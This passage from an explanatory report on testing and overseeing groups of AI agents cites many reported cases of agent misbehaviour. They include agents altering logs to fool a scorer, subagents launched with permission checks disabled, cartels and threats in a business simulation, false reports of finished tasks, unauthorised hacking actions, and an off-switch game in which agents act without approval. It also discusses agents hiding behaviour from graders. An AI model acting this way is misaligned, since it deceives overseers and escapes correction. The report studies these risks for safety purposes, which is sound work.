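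No one could read so much text in six days, so the investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, which could make its behaviour look more innocent. Some of the attackers had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that their AI assistants had deliberately misled them.

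The automatic classifier that sorted the messages by purpose was also unreliable. It was so poor at distinguishing attempts to fool the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators combined the two categories.

Any method that looks for the cause of a failure in an agent's log assumes that the log is accurate, but about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had altered. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer, not at human readers. More skilful alterations would have been harder to find, so the investigators could not rule them out.

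Wijk and colleagues still established a detailed sequence of events, including which agents found the main weaknesses and which ones organised the others. They could explain much less about why the models behaved this way, because they could not run the internal model that accounted for most of the attackers, and the agreed scope of their inquiry excluded how its behaviour had arisen in training.

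### Two market failures

Financial markets have faced the same problem for longer. After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, staff at two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, spent almost five months on their report. They traced the crash to a mutual fund's automated program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already volatile market.

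The fund's program aimed for its sales to make up 9% of recent trading, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This extra trading made the market look busier, so the program sold faster.

CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, disputed the account, saying that the fund had made less than 9% of the trades while its program was running and that more than half of its sales took place as prices were rising. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that these had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to illegal trading. But *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016)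 reconstructed the trading and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' original explanation fitted the data.

These explanations are partly compatible. The crash may have required a large seller, nervous buyers and fast traders together, much as the loss from the forged invoice required two mistakes. Nobody can rerun that afternoon without the fund's order to see whether the crash would still have happened.

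The failure of Knight Capital, a US trading firm, was much easier to explain. On 1 August 2012, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that a technician had installed new software on seven of eight order-handling servers and missed the last one. The new software reused an old setting, and on the eighth server that setting still switched on a program Knight had stopped using years before. The program didn't keep track of which customer orders it had already filled, so it kept sending more orders, and 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

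Knight's computers were trading with the whole market, but investigators could find the cause of the failure in one firm's records, because the eighth server would have sent far too many orders however other traders responded. In the Flash Crash, the effect of each order depended on how thousands of other traders and programs reacted.

Even at Knight, more than one thing went wrong. No second technician had checked the installation, and staff did not act on 97 automatic emails, sent before the market opened, that mentioned an error. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old program too.

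## What can tests show before deployment?

Tests can prove that a group of agents can fail. Enough runs without a failure can also put an upper bound on how often a particular group fails at one kind of task. Tests reveal much less about untested groups, and there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

### The number of possible groups

A developer with ten different agents needs ten tests to try each one alone, but those agents also form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Ten copies of one agent are easier to cover because the groups differ only in size, and there are nine possible sizes.

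Most operators have a choice of models. With six models available for a team of four agents, there are 126 possible mixes, counting only how many agents run on each model. If the operator can connect the agents in ten ways, such as in a chain or around a lead agent, and wants the team to do twenty kinds of task, there are 126 × 10 × 20 = 25,200 conditions to test. If it also matters which model fills which role, there are 259,200.

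One run per condition is not enough, because agents don't do the same thing every time. If a group of agents fails in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees 300 runs without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs without a failure, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs.

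Running each of the 25,200 conditions 300 times would take 7.56 million runs, which is unaffordable for long tasks. An episode of the benchmark from *Worse Together* used about 46 million tokens. At the input price of $8 per million tokens in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), before any discounts, one such episode would cost about $370, and 300 runs of a single condition would cost about $110,000.

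A tester could instead pick 300 conditions at random and run each one once. If no run fails, the average failure rate across the conditions is probably below 1%. But if 252 of the 25,200 conditions failed every time, the sample would still have about a 5% chance of missing them all. The average also applies to real use only if the conditions are as common there as in the test, and a hostile agent will look for the ones that fail, which can make them more common.

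Testers can sometimes predict the result for a combination they haven't tried. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best team design in 87% of new cases. But that model predicted success at assigned work, and rare harmful behaviour may follow different patterns.

### What developers test now

Developers publish a system card for most new models, reporting what they tested and found. In August 2026, Anderson found almost no multi-agent tests in these cards. The exceptions were a business simulation called Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

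Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, puts its multi-agent section in the chapter on capabilities. The section covers web research, programming and the software that runs a team of agents. The chapter on alignment, which deals with behaviour such as misleading users, has no heading about groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has the same arrangement. Capability tests can show whether a team gets more work done, but Shen and colleagues' AI organisations got better business results than single agents while behaving less ethically.

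Anthropic also monitors the agents its own staff use. The September card mentions very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents (helper agents that work under it) with their permission checks turned off. These cases and some other attempts to get around safeguards together made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. If each test run gave the model one opportunity, 300 runs would have at least a 97% chance of missing behaviour that rare. A test that supplies ready-made teammates would also miss it, because the model chose the subagents' settings itself.

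After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that started the incident. But the test involves only one model, and many of the agents in the attack joined after others had shown them how. Similarly, most of Vaid's agents were honest when working alone but cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

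Developers can now test single agents on a very large scale. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulated deployment of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Meanwhile, products are moving towards more contact between agents. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", agents that run all the time and handle any kind of task. These agents will probably meet one another often.

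Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse in detail, including cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers the automation of AI research and the risk of losing control of a model. None of the headings on those subjects mentions interaction between agents, but this is only weak evidence that the report omits multi-agent tests, since one could appear in a section about something else.

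Anderson's finding may already be partly out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one section of the new card's alignment chapter under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". The heading suggests that Anthropic has begun to assess how its models behave in large groups, for safety as well as capability.

### Vending-Bench Arena

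In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices to make as much money as it can. The Arena version puts several agents in the same place with competing machines. They can email one another to trade, negotiate or agree on prices, and each agent's score is the money it ends up with.

Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds in the Arena. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training aimed at business tasks. It left the training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

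This group test was useful because it revealed a problem, which the developer traced to a likely cause, and the next model did better. The behaviour appeared when Anthropic added the training and went away when Anthropic removed it, which is stronger evidence of the cause than a single change would be. Still, one model differs from the next in many ways, and the account does not separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

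The training was meant to stop other agents from exploiting Claude. Without it, the model may no longer threaten its rivals, but it may also be easier to cheat. To find out, a tester would need to run the new model against dishonest competitors and record both its behavior and its losses.

Developers would also need to repeat the test for each model. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes Vending-Bench results. The July and September cards have no heading for the benchmark, so their readers can't easily check whether the old behaviour has returned.

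### What different kinds of test can establish

Vending-Bench Arena is a closed simulation. Other ways to test a group of agents differ in how much the tester controls and how closely they resemble real use.

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted counterparts | How one agent responds to a known behaviour, such as lying at a fixed rate | How other agents would adapt to that response |
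| Closed simulation | What several agents do together, in conditions that the tester can repeat | Whether they would do the same with real users, money and systems |
| Live laboratory trial | That a failure can happen in realistic surroundings | How often it happens |
| Staged release | How one group performs in its actual job on a small scale | What happens on a larger scale or with unfamiliar agents |

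When the other agents in a test follow a script, testers can calculate a perfect score. Anthropic tested whether a listener could cope with a lying scout by comparing each model with two simple rules: believe every report, or ignore a scout once two others have contradicted it. A model's score therefore showed how much of the possible improvement it had achieved. But the scripted scout lied at the same rate whatever the listener did, while a real dishonest agent could stay honest until an important decision came up.

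In a closed simulation, every agent can adapt. Anthropic's game-building experiment ran groups of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours under three sets of instructions. Some groups were told only to form teams, some received a list of roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. The instructions made little difference to the quality of the games, a result that testing one agent could not have shown.

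A tester who counted only accepted code changes would have passed groups that failed to make a good game. Groups running on the newer models got most of their changes accepted, but all the games ran at a speed unsuitable for people and had controls that were hard to understand.

Simulations often use copies of a single model, which can distort the result. Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, so everyone's score collapsed. With a mix of models, cooperation might have broken down more gradually, or not at all.

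Models may also recognise that they are in a test. During automated safety audits, Anthropic scores its models' internal activity for signs of this. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5, the score was high enough to mean that the model's awareness of being tested had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Group tests, which these audits did not include, have the same weakness. It may be more serious there, since one agent that suspects a test can tell the others.

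Different tests can also rank the same models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. The four covered harmful requests, instructions hidden in documents or web pages, and pursuing a goal in ways the user would not want. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Unrelated rankings would often agree that much by chance.

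A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at spotting hidden instructions, so the benchmarks need not contradict one another. But a good score on one kind of safety is poor evidence about another. None of the four benchmarks focused on multi-agent risks, one of the survey's ten categories, so a high ranking on the benchmarks would be even weaker evidence about how a model behaves in a group.

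### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trial of six agents in February 2026. Four ran on the Kimi K2.5 model and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, long-term memory and an email account. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. People and agents talked to one another on Discord, a chat service.

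Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often trying to make them fail. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed private information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Several reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email account instead. It did so after the researcher approved twice, lost access to its mail, and never made sure the secret was gone.

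Even simple instructions could take days to get right. One agent, told to check email and reply when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers first asked it to find its own way to track its replies, and eventually told it to answer only unread messages.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures are possible, which takes only one example. They did not try to estimate how common the failures are. The participants were looking for weaknesses, and the set-up let untrusted people talk to the agents, contrary to the software's own security advice. The trial also provides less evidence about interaction between agents than its design suggests, because people started most of the agents' actions and the agents rarely used the tools that would have let them work unprompted.

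Live trials can also hurt people outside the laboratory. Shapira and colleagues kept their agents on isolated machines, but the agents could still send email. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. The institute no longer allows internet access by default, which makes its tests safer but less like the conditions in which people will use the models.

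### Releasing a group in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations expose a group of agents to real consequences step by step. No single method is reliable enough, so they want evidence from simulations, records of real use, comparisons with existing systems and deliberate attacks to agree before the next step. They judge each method by its validity, which includes whether it measures what it is supposed to and whether its results match what later happens in practice.

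The company whose agents handle new employees could first run the agents on copies of old records, then let them work alongside staff without the power to change anything. Next, the agents could process a few real hires with a person approving each step. The company would remove the approvals only after comparing the agents' work with the staff's.

The early stages are better at limiting damage than at finding rare faults. If the agents mishandle one hire in 1,000, a trial with 100 hires has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A small trial can also miss problems that depend on scale, such as the traffic swings that began only when more navigation agents used the same roads.

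Starting with a few agents and adding more later suits a company that controls all the agents involved, but a company cannot ask the rest of a market to do the same.

### Can a group do more than its members?

Developers also need to know whether a group has dangerous abilities that its members lack. Anthropic's search for security flaws is one of the few direct comparisons of cooperating and independent agents, and the evidence is mixed. On Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3.2.

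But this threefold difference disappears in the parts of the code that both searched, so much of the group's advantage may have come from its freedom to search elsewhere. An independent agent could have that freedom too. The choice of model also made a large difference, since a cooperating group on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

Cooperation still adds something. Anyone who judged the danger from the independent agents alone would have missed 254 of the 266 flaws the group found. Anderson also argues that cooperation helps real attacks more than it helps this kind of search. Many agents acting at once leave defenders less time to respond, and one agent can tell the others what kind of weakness to look for, but a count of flaws per token measures neither advantage.

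A fairer test would give both sides the same code, the same number of tokens and the same freedom to choose where to search. The only difference would be whether the agents could communicate.

### A workable test protocol

An operator that runs all of its own agents can learn a lot without trying every combination:

1. Record the population, including the version of each model, the number of agents, their roles and permissions, and who can send messages to whom. The results apply only to this population.
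2. Give the same tasks to a single agent and, if there are several users, to one coordinator that serves them all. Both should get the same instructions and the same total budget as the team.
3. Vary the number of agents and the mix of models. Include a group larger than the one you plan to use, because crowding can begin suddenly.
4. Replace one member with an agent that makes mistakes and, in separate runs, with one that lies or cheats.
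5. Measure the whole group. Useful figures include total spending, harm to outsiders, the share of errors that other agents corrected, how many agents copied the planted fault, and what each user received in the end.
6. Repeat each condition, and count runs instead of agents. Ten agents that influence one another in one run do not provide ten independent results.
7. Test again whenever the population changes.

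Planting a faulty agent in the group saves testers much time. If an agent cheats in one job out of 10,000, a tester might need thousands of runs to see the first case. With a planted cheat, every run provides evidence about whether the other agents copy the cheating, report it or ignore it. The tester can separately measure how often cheating starts by running single agents, which is cheaper.

The number of test runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a single agent fails 5% of the time and a team fails 25% of the time. A tester needs about 50 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the team fails 10% of the time, the tester needs about 435 runs of each.

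A modest test programme might use four group sizes and three mixes of models, and test each combination with a sound, faulty or dishonest agent in the same position. That gives 36 conditions, and 30 runs of each make 1,080 runs. If a condition produces no failures, its failure rate is probably below 10%. If there are no failures in any condition, the average rate across them is probably below 0.3%. These tests can catch a team that often goes wrong, but they can't certify one for work in which a single failure would be a disaster. For that, the operator would need safeguards that don't depend on the agents behaving well, such as hard limits on what they can do.

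These results go out of date quickly. Anthropic published system cards for new models on 9 June, 24 July and 1 September 2026 and released another model on 9 November. An operator that uses models from several developers could face a change every few weeks. It can limit the work by rerunning a small, fixed set of test conditions after each update and repeating the whole programme only if those results change.

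In an open market, the operator may not know when to test again, because other firms can change their agents without telling anyone. The operator can use publicly available models as stand-ins for the agents it expects to meet, and rerun the tests on a schedule. If the tests find no problems, that result applies to the real agents only as far as the stand-ins behave like them.

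## Why is a group of agents harder to correct or stop?

A group of agents is harder to correct because it can act faster than people can review, no single switch stops every agent, and some effects remain after a shutdown. Agents that would each accept correction on their own may also resist it as a group. An operator that runs the whole group can fix much of this with clear authority and automatic limits. When the agents belong to different organisations, there may be no one who can apply those fixes to all of them.

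### The four steps of correction

To correct a failing system, people have to notice the problem, decide what to do, reach every agent involved and restore a safe state.

A group of agents can act faster than people can notice its errors. Suppose 50 agents each ask for approval of one action a minute. In an eight-hour day they make 24,000 requests. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can handle 240, so the company needs 100 reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when there are too few, reviewers start to trust the agents' output, tire of repeated requests and approve them by reflex. It suggests setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing the agents down when requests exceed it. A company can also put known errors in the queue and count how many its reviewers catch.

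Somebody then needs the authority to act. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alert about their agents but let the test continue. The decision is harder when agents depend on each other. If a hospital stops its booking agent, the agents that arrange tests and transport may keep working from old appointments, so whoever stops one agent has to know which others rely on it.

A stop order may not reach every agent. An agent that has launched helpers can shut down while they keep running, so Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervising agent pass every shutdown on to its helpers, and that each helper have a time limit in case the signal fails. An agent can also miss a change to its instructions. In one of their examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its spending limit only at the start of several days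 of negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. In an open network, no central body can order all the agents to stop.

Restoring a safe state can be the hardest step. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts while helping organise an event. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Correcting o3 alone would not have helped, because the mistake had spread to the shared files and other agents' memories.

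An operator that returns its agents to a saved state has to restore the whole group together. If it restores only a purchasing agent to Monday's state, the supplier's agent still has Tuesday's order, and the purchasing agent may place the same order again. Once goods have shipped or data has reached another organisation, the operator needs that organisation's cooperation, a contract or a court to reverse the transfer. A cooling-off period before each deal takes effect gives people time to cancel.

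### Agents that wait alone but not together

Agents are easier to correct if they are corrigible, meaning willing to let the people responsible for them correct them, change them or shut them down. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors, gives a reason an agent might be corrigible. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or turn the agent off. If the agent is unsure what the person wants, waiting is useful because the person can block a harmful action.

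Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 60% chance of gaining $10 and a 40% chance of losing $10. Acting is worth $2 on average. Waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth $6, because the person blocks the plan whenever it would lose money. Waiting is better as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether this willingness survives in a group. They call an agent individually corrigible if, with every other agent switched off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, everyone waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Second, in every Nash equilibrium, waiting must be at least as good for each agent as its other options.

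In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them 40/60. Each agent expects its own campaign to make a small profit and the other to make an equally small loss. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. The table shows the profit agent 1 expects, then the profit agent 2 expects.

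| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. When agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting for approval and 0.48 from acting without it, and the same holds for agent 2 when agent 1 is off. But if agent 2 is on and waits, agent 1 prefers to act, because if it waited, the manager could run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 does better by acting too. In the only equilibrium, both launch without approval, although each expects a better result if both wait.

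In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example with a different structure, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each prefers to wait if the other waits, and to act if the other acts. A reliable promise to wait would solve this problem but not the advertising one, where agent 1 would rather act even if it were certain that agent 2 would wait.

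Corrigibility does carry over when the effects of the agents' actions simply add up. Whatever one agent contributes is then the same whether the other acts or waits, so it cannot change the other's choice. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but show that small departures from adding up can break it. If an agent's beliefs about its action's value follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, it is corrigible alone when

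|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 from its action would wait. If running both actions together adds a bonus of 0.15, its expected gain when the other agent acts becomes 0.55, and it no longer waits. An agent that started at 0.2 would stay within the limit. Agents that are very unsure of their own judgement therefore have some protection, while those near the limit have almost none.

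The model has two agents that choose at the same time, cannot talk to each other and never update their beliefs, and the paper includes no tests of language models. The failure also depends on the manager making mistakes, because neither agent could gain by acting first if the manager always chose correctly. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes a similar point about single agents, which can stop being corrigible if the person is irrational or if asking for feedback carries a penalty.

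The simplest remedy is a hard limit on the agents' permissions, which is outside the model. In the advertising example, to "act" means to override the manager's off switch, and a hard limit would prevent that. An operator can limit its own agents this way, but one country cannot limit another country's agents.

### When safety is nobody's job

A team can also go uncorrected because no member checks the final result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with the sepsis, news and consulting jobs from Shen and colleagues' study. For the two software jobs, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. The researchers compared these teams with single agents on five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

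The sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would raise the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit. Teams running on Mythos Preview caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, while the gap for Sonnet 4.6 was only about one point. On the news job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one job predicted how its teams would do on the other.

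The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap. The table shows how many percentage points safer each arrangement was than the basic team across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Share of recommended articles that were not false |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
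| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file. The safety document was a set of requirements for the whole program that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Only the lead and the document together worked fairly reliably on both jobs. Even then, part of the gap on the news job remained with Opus 4.6.

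To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did these things less often than single agents. When an agent did notice harm, it sometimes ignored the problem, explained it away or said another agent should fix it. This is the diffusion of responsibility that Shen and colleagues had suspected. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the overall result.

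On the sepsis job, the gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9 once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. By this measure, diffusion of responsibility accounts for 84% of the gap. On the news job it accounts for only 16%, which is not statistically significant. These percentages show an association but don't prove causation, because the researchers assigned the team designs at random and only observed the behaviours. The AI model that recorded the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced what it recorded, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

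Group chat let agents raise concerns but didn't make any agent responsible for acting on them. Its effect depended heavily on the model. On the sepsis job, group chat raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and lowered it by three with Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work, with each review covering one coder's part, didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program.

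Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap, and neither did sending every concern to the manager, which could read the files but not edit them. But the lead had a duty to check the whole program and could also repair it. Teams with a lead tested the sepsis program and fixed problems more often. The document hardly changed how often agents tested or fixed the program, and seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious. That would explain why the lead and the document worked better together.

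A higher safety score is not always an improvement, since a program that treated every patient for sepsis would score 100% while ignoring the budget. The study also covers only Claude models. But naming a lead takes one instruction, so operators can easily test it on their own teams.

### Stopping first and finding the cause later

A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, so nobody has to diagnose the fault first. At Knight Capital, an automatic cap on total orders could have limited the loss before anyone knew that one server was running old software.

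Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies from 3.25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

During the Flash Crash of 2010, an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover, long before regulators had explained the crash. But the pause covered only futures, and some shares traded for as little as a penny in the minutes that followed. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because it then required a fall of at least 10%, and the market fell about 9%.

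The US circuit breaker paused trading on four days in March 2020, and the market did not go on to reach the 13% limit on any of them. The pauses may have calmed investors, but nobody knows how prices would have moved without them.

A circuit breaker can also cause the fall it is meant to stop. Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators then suspended the system. The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell at once. Chinese shares were already under pressure, though, so the case doesn't prove that the breaker caused the falls.

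Agents could produce a stronger rush than people, because many copies of one model may work out the same limit and react at once. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the limit from agents that share a resource. But honest firms can't plan around a hidden limit, and agents may learn roughly where it is after a few halts.

Limits on single agents are easier to set. Reid and colleagues suggest capping how often an agent acts, how much it uses in total and how often it calls each tool. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents' programs requested a slot 30 times a second. A cap of one request a second would have cut each program's traffic by about 97%. Such a cap works whether the agent is malicious, confused or competing with other agents. It does little against harm that takes only one action, such as leaking a password.

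The right limit depends on the cost of a false alarm. If stopping a group for an hour costs $2,000 and a real fault would do $100,000 of damage in that time, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%. Justifying a stop therefore takes far less evidence than identifying the cause. For agents that run a power grid or monitor patients, stopping can itself be dangerous, so the breaker has to switch to a safe fallback.

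A circuit breaker also needs a shared point where it can stop activity. An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it, but agents that negotiate by email have no such point.

### Fixes that create new hazards

A safety lead makes correction easier but also becomes a single point of failure. If eight coders each have an independent 20% chance of catching a fault, together they catch it 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83% of the time. A lead that catches 90% of faults does better alone, and adding it to the eight raises the total to about 98%. But if the coders stop checking because safety is the lead's job, the total falls to 90%, and an attacker only has to fool the lead.

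The lead is also an attractive target because it can change any file. Reid and colleagues describe a failure called the confused deputy, in which an agent without permission to do something asks an agent with permission to do it, and the second agent assumes the request is legitimate. They recommend checking every sensitive action against the authority of the person behind it, however trustworthy the agent relaying the request seems.

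Developers can instead try to train agents to behave better in groups, but Anderson argues that each kind of training brings its own hazard.

| What training rewards | Intended benefit | Possible hazard | Evidence for the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as a helper under another agent | Large jobs get done | Agents abandon their own task for one that a group assigns | OpenAI believes such training contributed to the Hugging Face attack |
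| Resisting hostile agents | Others cannot exploit the agent | It bullies rivals, or clings to its goal when people try to correct it | Bullying appeared in Vending-Bench Arena; lower corrigibility is a conjecture |
| Competing for profit | Better business results | Cartels, threats and attempts to gain power over other agents | Vending-Bench Arena |
| Contributing more than teammates | Less free-riding | Agents claim false credit or hide their work so that others cannot copy it | A conjecture |

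Training agents to defer more makes them easier to stop only if they defer to the people responsible for them. If they obey any confident message, they also become easier to recruit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face deferred to the wrong authority, their own message board. Developers would need to train agents to distinguish legitimate authority from a confident message, and give them a reliable way to check who sent an instruction.

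Adding an AI grader to punish bad behaviour during training may not work either. Anderson points out that if the behaviour still earns a high reward, training will favour agents that hide it from the grader, possibly with one another's help.

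## What would governance of interacting agents require?

When agents belong to different owners, somebody has to be responsible for what the agents do together. Most current rules assign duties to each party separately, such as the company that develops a model or the business that uses it. If every party meets its duties and the agents still cause harm, the victim may have nobody to claim compensation from.

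### Three firms and one power cut

Suppose three firms' agents buy electricity for a block of flats. One charges residents' cars, one runs the heating, and one manages batteries in the basement. The building's supply can carry 100 kilowatts, and a national rule lets each service draw up to 40. Each agent waits for cheap power. One night the price drops at 2 a.m., all three draw 40 kilowatts at once, and the main fuse blows. By the time an engineer arrives, 40 households have each lost €100 of food, and the ground-floor bakery has lost €6,000 of sales.

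Each firm kept to the legal limit and tested its agent before installing it. The developers of the underlying models had also done safety checks.

It is easy to show that all three agents were causes here, because if any one had been absent, the load would have been 80 kilowatts and the fuse would have held. Showing that any firm was at fault is much harder. Each firm can say that it obeyed the rule and knew nothing of the others' plans. A court might decide that a careful firm would have asked what else was using the supply, but it could hardly expect similar checks from firms whose agents meet for a few seconds in an online market.

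A controller that limits the total load would have prevented the power cut, but no rule required anyone to install one. The landlord or the network company could take on that duty. An open network of agents may have no equivalent of either.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that no liability framework covers coordination failures in which no single agent's action is harmful. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly addressing liability for autonomous agents by mid-2026, and courts were applying older law by analogy, with inconsistent results. It advises businesses to assume that the deployer, the firm using the agent, will be liable unless a contract assigns liability elsewhere. The power cut involved three deployers with no contract between them, so this advice does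 not identify which one would be liable.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, divides duties between the providers that develop models or systems and the deployers that use them. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's preliminary view is that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover agents.

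That brings each agent under the Act, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for the agents' joint effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act implicitly assumes that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that the people involved have clearly separate roles. In the block of flats, the car charger became riskier when another firm installed batteries in the basement, although nobody had changed the charger.

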